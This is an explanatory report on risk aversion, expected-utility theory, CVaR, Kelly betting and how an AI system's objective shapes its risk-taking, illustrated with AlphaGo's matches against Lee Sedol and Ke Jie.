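# Does expected-value maximisation make machines reckless or cautious? How AI systems and people take risks

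## What it means to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking

A risk attitude is how a decision-maker weighs the average payoff of an uncertain option against the spread of its possible outcomes. A risk-averse decision-maker accepts a lower average in return for less spread, a risk-neutral one considers only the average, and a risk-seeking one accepts a lower average in return for more spread. Economists and philosophers developed these ideas in decision theory for people choosing among lotteries, insurance policies and investments. The ideas apply equally to an AI system that trades shares or recommends a medical treatment, since it too has to choose before the outcome is known.

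Some possible machines are cautious and others are reckless, though it is easy to assume that all of them are one or the other. A cautious machine plays the odds, so it never takes long shots, which are options that probably fail but pay a great deal if they succeed. People sometimes do very well by taking them. A reckless machine maximises an average and will stake everything on one bet if the average payoff is high enough.

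### A half-chance of 100

A gamble is an option with more than one possible payoff, each with its own probability. Its expected value is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The average payoff over many tosses comes close to 50, though no single toss pays that amount.

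Suppose someone holds a ticket for this toss and a buyer offers cash for it. The lowest price the holder would accept is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value exactly as much as the gamble. The expected value minus the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines as the most income a person would give up to be rid of the risk. A holder whose lowest price is 41 has a risk premium of 9 and is risk-averse. One whose lowest price is 50 is risk-neutral, and one whose lowest price is 58 is risk-seeking.

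Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954, translated from a Latin paper of 1738) explains why someone might sell a gamble for less than its expected value. It begins with a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The odds are the same for both men, so the difference must come from how much the money is worth to each of them, which is called its utility. Expected utility is calculated in the same way as expected value, but with the utility of each payoff in place of the payoff itself.

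Bernoulli also supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, so one more ducat adds half as much utility for someone with twice the wealth. Adding up the utility from these small gains gives a logarithmic formula, in which the utility of wealth *w* is log *w*.

Someone who starts with 100 has either 100 or 200 after the coin toss. Their expected utility is ½ log 100 + ½ log 200, which equals log √(100 × 200), or about log 141.4. A sure wealth of 141.4 has the same utility, so the certainty equivalent of the toss is about 41 and the risk premium is about 9.

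### Why a curve that flattens produces caution

The logarithm is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply. Going from a wealth of 150 to 200 adds 0.29 units of utility (in natural logarithms), while falling to 100 subtracts 0.41. At even odds, the toss between 100 and 200 is therefore worse than a sure 150, although the possible gain and loss are equal in money.

The same holds for any concave curve and any gamble. A straight line between two points on the curve runs below it, so the average of the two utilities is lower than the utility of the average. HET Website proves that, for any utility function that increases with wealth, a decision-maker is risk-averse about every gamble exactly when the curve is concave, risk-neutral when it is straight, and risk-seeking when it is convex (steeper as wealth rises).

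Bernoulli concluded from this that even a fair bet leaves both players worse off. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair toss, each player's prospects are worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, by his rule, a loss of about 13. A player who starts with 200 and makes the same bet loses only about 6.

He added that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however great the possible gain. This follows from the formula, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no prize can make up for that. A machine that maximises the average of log wealth will therefore never accept a bet with any chance of total loss. A machine that maximises average wealth may well accept one, so the fear that maximisers are reckless is correct in its case. For example, a coin toss that returns 2.1 times the stake on heads and nothing on tails gives back an average of 1.05 for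 every unit staked, so this second machine would stake everything it has.

### Measuring how risk-averse a decision-maker is

One might try to measure risk aversion by how sharply the utility curve bends. The trouble is that doubling every utility changes no choice but doubles the bend. The standard measure, which goes back to Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and to the economist Kenneth Arrow, divides the bend by the slope:

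absolute risk aversion = −u″(w) / u′(w)

For a small gamble, the risk premium is roughly half the gamble's variance times the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. Multiplying this coefficient by wealth gives relative risk aversion. Economists widely use two families of utility function, one with constant absolute risk aversion and the other with constant relative risk aversion.

The first family, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), has the form u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw), where a larger *a* means more caution. If *a* is 0.01 and starting wealth is zero, heads has a utility of 1 − exp(−1) = 0.632 and tails a utility of 0, for an average of 0.316. A sure 38 has the same utility, so the risk premium is 12. (The approximation gives ½ × 2,500 × 0.01 = 12.5.) Someone with this utility function would sell the ticket for 38 whatever their starting wealth, because that wealth multiplies every exponential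 in the comparison by the same factor, which cancels out.

The second family has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Its utility function is u(w) = w^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or log *w* when ρ equals 1. Here caution depends on the size of the gamble relative to wealth. Someone with log utility and wealth of 1,000 values a half-chance of 1,000 at 414, ten times the earlier figure, but values the original half-chance of 100 at almost its expected value of 50. Arrow thought that real people, too, become readier to take a given gamble as they get richer. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, restate Pratt's result that if absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, so does the risk premium for a given gamble.

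The table works out certainty equivalents for five utility curves. The last column prices a long shot with an expected value of 100.

| Utility of wealth *w* | Half-chance of 100, starting wealth 100 | Half-chance of 100, starting wealth 1,000 | 1-in-100 chance of 10,000, starting wealth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *w* | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Logarithmic (CRRA, ρ = 1) | 41.4 | 48.8 | 4.7 |
| CRRA, ρ = 2 | 33.3 | 47.6 | 1.0 |
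| CARA, *a* = 0.01 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 1.0 |
| Convex: *w*² | 58.1 | 51.2 | 915 |

All five decision-makers know the odds perfectly and maximise an average. The linear one would pay up to 100 for a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning 10,000, so calculating machines need not avoid long shots. The CARA one would pay only 1. Its utility can never rise above 1, and a gain of 500 already takes it from 0 to 0.993, so raising the prize to a million would not change the amount it would pay. The CARA and log investors value the coin toss similarly, at 38 and 41, but their prices for the long shot differ by nearly a factor of five. A test that uses only moderate gambles can therefore miss a large difference in risk attitude.

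Paying a risk premium is often sensible. Bernoulli gave the example of a merchant who ships goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to Petersburg at a time of year when five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, while the average loss is 500. With log utility, buying the insurance raises the merchant's expected utility if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and selling it raises the insurer's if he owns more than about 14,243.

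The same person can be risk-averse in some choices and risk-seeking in others. The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested in 1948 that people buy both insurance and lottery tickets because their utility curve is concave at low and high wealth and convex in between. Harry Markowitz objected that this would mean the very rich never take a fair bet, which is hard to reconcile with rich people gambling in Monte Carlo. He proposed measuring utility from a person's usual income instead. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, later made this idea central.

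### The St Petersburg game

The puzzle that prompted Bernoulli's paper came from his cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The first toss contributes ½ × 1 to the expected value, the second ¼ × 2, and the third ⅛ × 4. Every term is one half and there is no last term, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Nicolas observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for 20 ducats.

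With log utility, the game is worth only 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 4 to someone with 100 and about 6 to someone with 1,000. The Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached a similar answer, 2.9, in 1728 by using the square root of money as its utility.

These solutions work for this particular game, but if the prizes grow fast enough (*e* raised to the power 2ⁿ for heads on toss *n*, say), the expected logarithm becomes infinite too. A utility curve with a ceiling, such as CARA, keeps expected utility finite in every game of this kind, but it also produces the indifference to very large prizes that the table shows.

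### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Bernoulli took it for granted that people should maximise expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences between gambles and asked what would follow if those preferences hung together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the decision-maker can compare any two gambles.
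- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third gamble, with the same probability, into both A and B does not change which of them is better.

The theorem is that a decision-maker's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the decision-maker can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

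The continuity condition also gives us a way to measure utility. We can ask someone what chance of winning 100, and otherwise nothing, would be as good as a sure 50. Someone with log utility and a wealth of 100 would say 58%, our CARA decision-maker 62%, and a risk-neutral person 50%. Each answer is that person's utility for 50, on a scale where winning nothing is 0% and winning 100 is 100%.

The theorem doesn't fix the shape of the utility curve. Every row of the table satisfies all four conditions, including the row for the gambler who would pay 915 for the long shot. So an AI system can be proven "rational" in this sense and still be either cautious or reckless with money. The theorem also doesn't show that the system computes utilities internally, only that its choices fit the pattern.

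Engineers often determine the shape of an AI system's utility function. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) treats machine learning's reward and loss functions (the scores that training raises or lowers) as equivalents of utility functions. If a trading system's reward equals its profit, its designers have given it a linear utility for money, whether or not they thought about risk.

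The conditions are open to dispute. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who violates it will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up where they started with less money. Independence is more vulnerable. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices, given here with the Stanford Encyclopedia's numbers. The first is between $2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people choose the sure $2,400 in the first and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second.

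No utility curve fits both choices. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so anyone who prefers the $2,400 option in one pair should prefer it in the other. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these people are irrational or the condition is too strict.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes expected-utility maximisers as risk-neutral, while economists call an expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility curve risk-averse. The paper is referring to spread in utility, whereas economists are referring to spread in money. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. If those numbers are money, someone with a concave utility curve will prefer the first toss. If they are already utilities, both tosses have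 an expected utility of 4.5, and an expected-utility maximiser must be indifferent between them. Clatterbuck and colleagues think nearly everyone would see a difference, and they prefer to model risk attitudes separately from utility. In this report, "risk-averse" and "risk-neutral" refer to money or some other measurable payoff unless the text says otherwise.

### When nobody knows the odds

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known. Decision theorists, following the economist Frank Knight, call this risk. In most real choices the probabilities are unknown, which is called ambiguity. A mountaineer may have weather records for a peak, for example, but she still has to judge how far they apply to the day of her climb.

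Savage showed in 1954 that a decision-maker can have coherent preferences even when the probabilities are unknown. If those preferences satisfy his conditions, which resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's, they reveal both a utility function and a single set of personal probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people's choices reveal no single set of probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

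Ellsberg reported that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because the probabilities of red and black must add up to one.

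Ellsberg had gathered these answers informally, but he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that supported them. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call the phenomenon ubiquitous in the real world. Some theorists regard it as an error that more practice would correct. Ellsberg disagreed, because many reasonable people stand by their choices after seeing that they conflict with Savage's conditions.

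This aversion is separate from the risk aversion in the table, and a curved utility function does not produce it. A system that reduces each uncertainty to one probability will put the chance of red in the unknown urn at one half, because it has no reason to favour either colour. It will then value both urns identically, at $41 for a $100 prize if it has log utility and a wealth of $100. Such a system can be very cautious about known odds and still make no allowance for its 50% being a guess.

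## Finding out what the system maximises

Two systems can assign the same payoffs and probabilities to every option and still choose differently if they maximise different things. Suppose option A has a 90% chance of paying 10, option B has a 30% chance of paying 50, and option C has a 1% chance of paying 5,000. Each pays nothing if it fails, and none can lose money.

A system that picks whatever is most likely to succeed takes A. One that maximises expected value takes C, which has an average of 50, compared with 9 for A and 15 for B. One with logarithmic utility and a starting wealth of 100 takes B. So the first system fits the complaint that machines never take long shots, and the second fits the complaint that they will bet on anything with a high enough average. The table shows each option's score under these and other rules.

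| What the system maximises | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 30% | 1% | A |
| Expected value | 9 | 15 | 50 | C |
| Certainty equivalent, log utility, wealth 100 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 4.0 | B |
| CVaR, worst 20% of outcomes | 5 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Exponential objective, *b* = −0.01 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 1.0 | B |
| Exponential objective, *b* = +0.01 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 4,539 | C |
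| Chance of reaching 100 | 0% | 0% | 1% | C |

All of these scores are for a choice made only once. Repetition and the risk of ruin can change which option is sensible.

### Averaging only the bad outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average payoff over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 20%. Option A fails 10% of the time, so half of its worst 20% are failures, which pay nothing, and half are successes, which pay 10. Its CVaR is 5. Option B fails 70% of the time and option C 99% of the time, so their worst 20% are all failures and both have a CVaR of 0.

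Which option scores highest depends on the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over. Over the worst 10%, all three options tie at 0. A scores highest for fractions between 10% and 85%, B from there to about 99.3%, and C only above that. At 100%, CVaR is the expected value. Even at 99%, a system gives no weight to a prize that arrives 1% of the time, however large the prize is. The label "95% CVaR" often means the average over the worst 5%, not the worst 95%.

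No utility curve reproduces this rule. With a fraction of 20%, A scores 5 under CVaR, so it ranks above a sure 4. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the system gets its chosen option or nothing. Both options then have at least a 50% chance of yielding nothing, so both score 0 and A no longer ranks higher. That breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, so a system using CVaR is not an expected-utility maximiser. A designer might accept this in order to have a rule that concentrates on bad outcomes.

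### One number that sets the risk attitude

The exponential objective can produce caution or recklessness from the same formula:

(1/*b*) ln E[exp(*b*X)]

Here X is the payoff and E means the average over outcomes. The system multiplies each payoff by *b*, takes the exponential, and averages the results. It then takes the logarithm and divides by *b* to convert the average back into units of payoff. When *b* is negative, the exponential shrinks large payoffs towards zero, so poor outcomes have the most influence on the average and the system is risk-averse. When *b* is positive, the largest payoffs have the most influence and the system is risk-seeking. As *b* approaches zero, the score approaches the expected value.

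When *b* is negative, the score is the gamble's certainty equivalent under CARA utility. If the risk-aversion coefficient is *a*, a sure amount *c* is as good as the gamble when exp(−*ac*) equals E[exp(−*a*X)]. Taking logarithms gives *c* = −(1/*a*) ln E[exp(−*a*X)], which is the formula above with *b* = −*a*.

Even a small *b* can greatly change how the system values long shots. At *b* = −0.001 it prefers B to C, and at −0.1 it chooses A. At +0.01 it would pay 4,539 for a 1% chance of 5,000, so it would overpay for almost any lottery ticket with a large enough prize.

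Interpreting the size of *b* requires knowing the unit of payoff. If an engineer switches the records from dollars to cents and keeps *b* the same, every payoff becomes 100 times larger and the system behaves as though *b* were 100 times larger. The meaning of *b*'s sign also depends on what X measures. If X is a cost and the system minimises the formula, a positive *b* makes it cautious.

The variance approximation for small gambles holds here too, so the objective is roughly the expected value plus *b*/2 times the variance. The approximation is badly wrong for long shots such as C, which has a variance of 247,500, so it may mislead designers who use it directly. At *b* = −0.001, it values C at 50 − 124, or about −74, which means the system would pay to get rid of a ticket that cannot lose money. The full formula values C at about 10.

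### The most probable answer and the best action

Many AI systems are classifiers, which assign each case to a category. A medical classifier might give a patient a 10% chance of having an illness and a 90% chance of being healthy. If it reports only the most probable category, the result is "healthy". But whether a doctor should refer the patient for tests also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

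Suppose a missed illness counts as a loss of 50, a needless referral as a loss of 1, and a correct decision as no loss. If *p* is the probability of illness, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 50*p* and a referral has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Referral is better when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If the probability of illness is 10%, the expected loss is 5 for sending the patient home and 0.9 for a referral, so an expected-value maximiser refers.

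With 1,000 patients like this one, the most-probable-category rule sends everyone home. It is right about 900 of them and misses 100 illnesses, at a cost of 5,000. Referring everyone is right for only 100 patients but costs 900. A hospital that compared the two policies by accuracy would therefore choose the one with the far higher cost. That policy looks reckless, but it results from leaving the costs out of the classifier, not from a preference for risk.

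This calculation needs probabilities that match how often the outcome occurs. A classifier is calibrated at 10% if a tenth of the patients it scores at 10% are ill. If it gives 1% to a group in which 5% are ill, a hospital using the correct threshold will still send them home.

A similar gap exists in language models, which learn to give a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). Suppose someone asks a model whether two drugs are safe together, and it gives "yes" a probability of 95%. At this stage of training, the number is an estimate of how often text like this continues with "yes", not of how likely the drugs are to be safe. Even if the drugs were 95% likely to be safe, a 5% chance of serious harm could make "ask a pharmacist first" the better reply.

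Picking the most likely word at each step does not always produce the most likely sentence. If the first word is "Perhaps" with a probability of 60%, and ten equally likely endings can follow it, each of those sentences has a probability of 6%. If the first word is "No" with a probability of 40%, and only one ending can follow it, that sentence has a probability of 40%. A model that always picks the most likely word starts with "Perhaps", so it produces one of the 6% sentences instead of the 40% one. Post-training turns the model from a predictor into a policy by rewarding it for how it answers, and what that policy maximises depends on the reward.

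AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, lets us compare a network trained to predict experts' moves with a copy trained further to win. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the one who controls more of it wins. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions to predict which move an expert had played. It predicted the expert's move in 57% of new positions. They then trained a copy further by having it play earlier versions of itself and strengthening the choices that led to wins. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

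The original network, which predicted human moves, was still the better source of candidate moves when the full program searched ahead. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose from a varied range of promising moves, whereas the copy had concentrated on a single best one. The program used the original network to shortlist moves, then chose between them using estimates of who would win.

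### Needing to reach a target

Some systems maximise the probability of reaching a target. A system with a target of 100 will choose a 10% chance of 100 over a sure 50, although the gamble's expected value is only 10. A sure 50 misses the target, so the system values it the same as 0.

Maximising the probability of reaching a target is also a form of expected-utility maximisation. Utility is 0 below the target and 1 at or above it, so expected utility equals the probability of success. The system therefore satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but it is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking in general. If the target is 100, it will give up a sure 99 for a 1% chance of 100, but it will also choose a sure 100 over a 99% chance of a million.

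The system's choice among the three options depends on its target. It takes A if it needs 10, B if it needs 50, and C if it needs 51. It also takes A if it needs 100 and already has 95. Someone who saw only that last choice would think the system was cautious.

Such behaviour is sensible when falling short is as bad as getting nothing, as it might be for someone who needs the full fare to get home. It is a mistake when the target is a proxy for something that comes in degrees. A trading system rewarded for meeting a quarterly quota has a reason to gamble if it is behind late in the quarter, and to stop trading if it has already met the quota, even though its owner cares about every dollar. An AI agent that earns a reward only if its program passes every test has no reason to prefer a program that passes most of them to one that passes none.

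### AlphaGo played for the win, not the score

In AlphaGo, the best-known system of this kind, Silver and colleagues set the reward at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. If *p* is the chance of winning, the expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so maximising the expected reward is the same as maximising the chance of winning. AlphaGo was therefore a target-seeker in points, even though it maximised expected reward. An 80% chance of winning by 20 points has an expected reward of 0.6, while a 99% chance of winning by half a point has an expected reward of 0.98.

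In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, explained that the program tries to maximise its probability of winning (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). Because the size of the lead doesn't count, such a program would choose a half-point lead over a 10-point lead if the smaller one were more certain to win. The narrow result therefore does not show that Ke came close to winning.

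AlphaGo had played the same way a year earlier in its five-game match against Lee Sedol. Every game ended in resignation, so there were no final margins. But Irpan (2016) connected apparently bad moves in the second game, which gave up points and puzzled commentators, to the way designers build game programs to maximise the chance of winning. In a lecture given before the match had finished, the computer scientist Martin Müller said that in the third game AlphaGo "relaxes" once it is ahead but keeps a safe lead (Müller 2016, *Mastering the Game of Go*).

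Not every loss of points fits this explanation. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, studied the program's data from the fifth game. In *Challenge Match*, he describes an exchange at moves 58 and 59 in which AlphaGo let a whole group of its stones die, and its estimated chance of winning barely changed. That estimate had been only 56% at move 26, so AlphaGo was hardly protecting a won game. Fan calls the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, but notes that the dead stones proved useful later. By move 68 the estimate was above 70%.

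VentureBeat's headline is also only partly right about avoiding risks. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes exchanges that "pay a definite price for uncertain profit", in which AlphaGo strengthens the opponent's territory in return for influence elsewhere on the board. Most players avoid them. A program that maximises its chance of winning will trade certain points for uncertain ones, or the reverse, depending on which helps it win, so its attitude to risking points changes with the position.

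Designers could have rewarded the margin instead. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues explain that this produces weaker play because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of 0.45. Another wins by 60 points 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 5, for an average of 1.5. A program that maximises the average margin plays the second move, the equivalent of option C, and loses nine games in ten, even though only winning counts.

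Morandin and colleagues wanted a program that keeps its lead without falling into this trap. Their program estimates its chance of winning both at the real score and with imaginary points added or taken away. When it is ahead, it averages over scores that are less favourable to it, so throwing away points lowers the number it maximises. When it is behind, it gives itself a bonus. They tried this on a board of 7 × 7 lines, rather than the full 19 × 19.

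### What went wrong in the fourth game

AlphaGo's only loss to Lee, in the fourth game, began with a bad estimate. The desperation for which people often cite the game came later. Lee surprised AlphaGo with move 78, in the centre, and it answered badly. Hassabis wrote at the time that the program had "thought" it was doing well, then clarified that he meant only the output of its value network, the part that estimates who will win. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes his figures: the output was around 70% at move 79 and dived at move 87. For those eight moves, AlphaGo played as if it were ahead. Müller adds that it needed to compromise at this point and made matters much worse by trying to keep everything.

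AlphaGo then began to play strange moves. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) records that these moves lost points while AlphaGo was behind, and that Lee answered accurately until it resigned. Mile Gu of Nanyang Technological University, quoted by 9to5Google, attributed the moves to the program's objective. When every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, a program that maximises this chance will turn to moves that reverse the game unless the opponent finds the one right reply. It gains nothing by keeping a loss small, because losing by 30 points is no worse for it than losing by 2.

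That explains why AlphaGo would gamble, but not why it gambled so badly. As the Go programmer Anders Kierulf pointed out, moves 87 and 161 were threats that Lee could easily refute. In *Wishful Thinking*, he puts much of the blame on the search. AlphaGo estimated a move's value by averaging over many simulated continuations, and in some of these the opponent ignored the threat. Suppose a threat wins whenever Lee ignores it, and he ignores it in a tenth of the simulations. The threat will then seem to have at least a 10% chance of working, even though a professional would answer it every time. Kierulf argues that the program should have assumed the best reply in such cases instead of averaging. With unlimited simulations the search would converge on the best play anyway, but AlphaGo had limited time.

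In the fourth game, AlphaGo was therefore willing to gamble, as a target-seeker is, but it also misjudged the odds in two ways. With accurate odds, a program that maximised its chance of winning might still have abandoned solid play, but it would have set traps that a player of Lee's strength might miss. Changing the objective can also help a program that is behind. Kierulf's program, SmartGo, adjusts the score internally until it seems to have a good chance of winning, then plays sensible moves and waits for its opponent to make a mistake. He doubted that this would work well for AlphaGo, because its value network had learned to recognise who was winning but not by how much.

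### Move 37 was not a long shot

According to Google's account of the match, the probability that a human would play AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was 1 in 10,000. This is not the probability that the move would work, so it doesn't show that a machine will take a gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Google Arts & Culture traces the number to AlphaGo's own calculations of what a player would choose, the kind of estimate its network for predicting expert moves produces.

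AlphaGo played the move that its search had visited most often. In each simulation, the search followed the move with the highest sum of its average estimated result and a bonus proportional to how likely an expert was to play it. The bonus shrank each time the search returned to the move, so the estimated result counted for more and more.

Bailey (2017) reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a small bonus. AlphaGo had probably learned that value by playing against itself, since human games would not have supplied it. Bailey also thinks AlphaGo could easily have missed the move, because its search involves chance and might never have tried it.

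Move 37 was improbable in the sense that few human players would have chosen it, but AlphaGo did not rate it as likely to fail. A system that always copied the most probable human move would have missed it, along with Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Google also gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

### How to identify a system's objective

Someone who cannot see inside a system can change the options and check whether its choice changes. The table shows what six systems would do with variations on A, B and C if they knew the odds and followed their rules exactly.

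| Variation | Chance of success | Expected value | Log utility, wealth 100 | Exponential, *b* = −0.01 | CVaR, worst 20% | Chance of gaining 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | A | C | B | B | A | C |
| All payoffs 100 times larger | A | C | A | A | A | A |
| All payoffs 100 times smaller | A | C | C | C | A | No preference |
| Starting wealth of 10,000 | A | C | C | B | A | C |
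| A costs 90 when it fails | A | C | B | B | B or C | C |

A single choice reveals little about what a system maximises. The system that maximises expected value and the one that maximises the chance of gaining 100 both take C at first, and their choices differ only when the payoffs are larger. Changing the starting wealth distinguishes logarithmic utility from the exponential objective. Making A's failure costly identifies the system that considers only the chance of success, because it is the only one that still takes A.

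Real systems also make errors, and several objectives can fit the same few choices. Anyone who can obtain the design documents, or question the people who built the system, should ask:

1. What exactly earns a reward or a better score in training, and is that the thing the owner cares about? "It maximises expected value" is not an answer until someone says the expected value of what.
2. Does ten times the payoff earn ten times the score? A ceiling, a pass mark, a quota or a logarithm each changes which long shots are worth taking.
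3. What are the probabilities about? They may describe whether an action will work, or only what a person would do or write in the same situation.
4. Where do the costs of different mistakes enter? If the system only reports the likeliest category, someone else has to set the threshold for acting, and somebody should have checked that its 2% means 2%.
5. Over what does it maximise: the next word, the next move, the whole task or a year's results?
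6. What odds did it assign when it made a choice that looks reckless or timid? Without a record like the 70% at move 79, nobody can tell a strange objective from a wrong estimate.

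## Working out the effect of repeated bets, ruin and tiny chances

A system that maximises expected value looks most reckless when it can keep betting its winnings. For example, a player starts with 100 and can bet ten times, each time with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it.

Each unit staked returns 1.2 on average, so a player who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds their expected wealth is 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 619. But a single loss leaves the player with nothing, and the chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 102,400 is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

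A player who stakes only 20% of their current wealth each time has an expected wealth of 148 after ten rounds and a median of about 122, the result of six wins and four losses. Ten straight losses would still leave them with 11.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Expected wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth | Chance of losing more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 122 | 116 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 148 | 122 | 5.5% |
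| 40% | 216 | 98 | 37% |
| 100% | 619 | 0 | 99.4% |

The common defence of expected value, that luck averages out in the long run, works when a player stakes the same amount each time, because the results add up. Here the results multiply, and a longer run makes ruin more likely for a player who stakes everything. After 100 rounds, that player has an expected wealth of about 8 billion but less than one chance in 10²² of having any money left. As *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios* (2007) points out, rare events strongly influence the expected value of wealth that grows by multiplication.

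Someone who maximises expected wealth would also stake everything on a much smaller advantage, as with the coin toss in the first section. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) notes that they will bet as much as the rules permit.

### Where the 20% comes from

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that a gambler should stake whatever share of their wealth makes it grow fastest in the long run. If the share is *f*, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many rounds, the proportion of wins approaches the probability of winning, *p*, so the growth rate per round approaches

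g(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

The slope of this function is zero at the best share, which gives *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), so *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, the best share is 20%. If *p* is one half or less, the gambler should not bet.

The formula for g(*f*) also gives the expected logarithm of wealth after one round for someone who starts with 1. Kelly's gambler therefore stakes the same share as a person with Bernoulli's log utility. The logarithm of final wealth is the sum of the logarithms of the rounds' multipliers, so this person can treat each round separately and stake 20% however many rounds remain.

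Wealth grows by about 2% a round at Kelly's share and 1.5% at half that share, but slowly shrinks at double. Betting too much is therefore worse than betting too little. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) gives the main result in Kelly's favour, which is that with probability one, a Kelly bettor's wealth eventually exceeds that of anyone using a different fixed set of bets by any factor you like.

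*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) calls the assumptions behind Kelly's optimality "considerably unrealistic", although the method is popular with bettors. One problem is that the bettor has to know *p*. If a system estimates its chance of winning at 60% when it is really 55%, it stakes 20% of its money instead of 10%, and its long-run growth falls to just below zero. Many bettors therefore stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes full Kelly as rather aggressive and cites results suggesting that a fractional bet is equivalent to a full Kelly bet based on deliberately reduced estimates of the returns.

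### Samuelson's objection to Kelly

Some of Kelly's admirers make the stronger claim that repetition makes his strategy objectively the best, whatever the bettor's attitude to risk (*A general methodology to price and hedge derivatives in incomplete markets*). The economist Paul Samuelson rejected this in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971). He accepted that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer over a long enough sequence, but denied that this makes the strategy best for someone whose utility is not logarithmic.

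The more cautious utility function from the first section, constant relative risk aversion with ρ = 2, shows why. Someone with this utility does best by staking about 10% of her wealth. Over 100 rounds, she values that plan as highly as a sure 276. Kelly's plan would leave her richer than her own plan about 70% of the time, yet she values it at exactly 100, the same as not betting. Its bad runs are worse than her plan's, and she gives them more weight. More rounds would push the 70% towards 100%, but she would still value Kelly's plan at 100.

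Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, remarks that telling everyone to maximise growth amounts to calling every utility function except the logarithm irrational. As the horizon lengthens, the best policies for other utility functions move towards those for constant relative risk aversion. The logarithm is only one member of that family, so a long horizon doesn't single it out.

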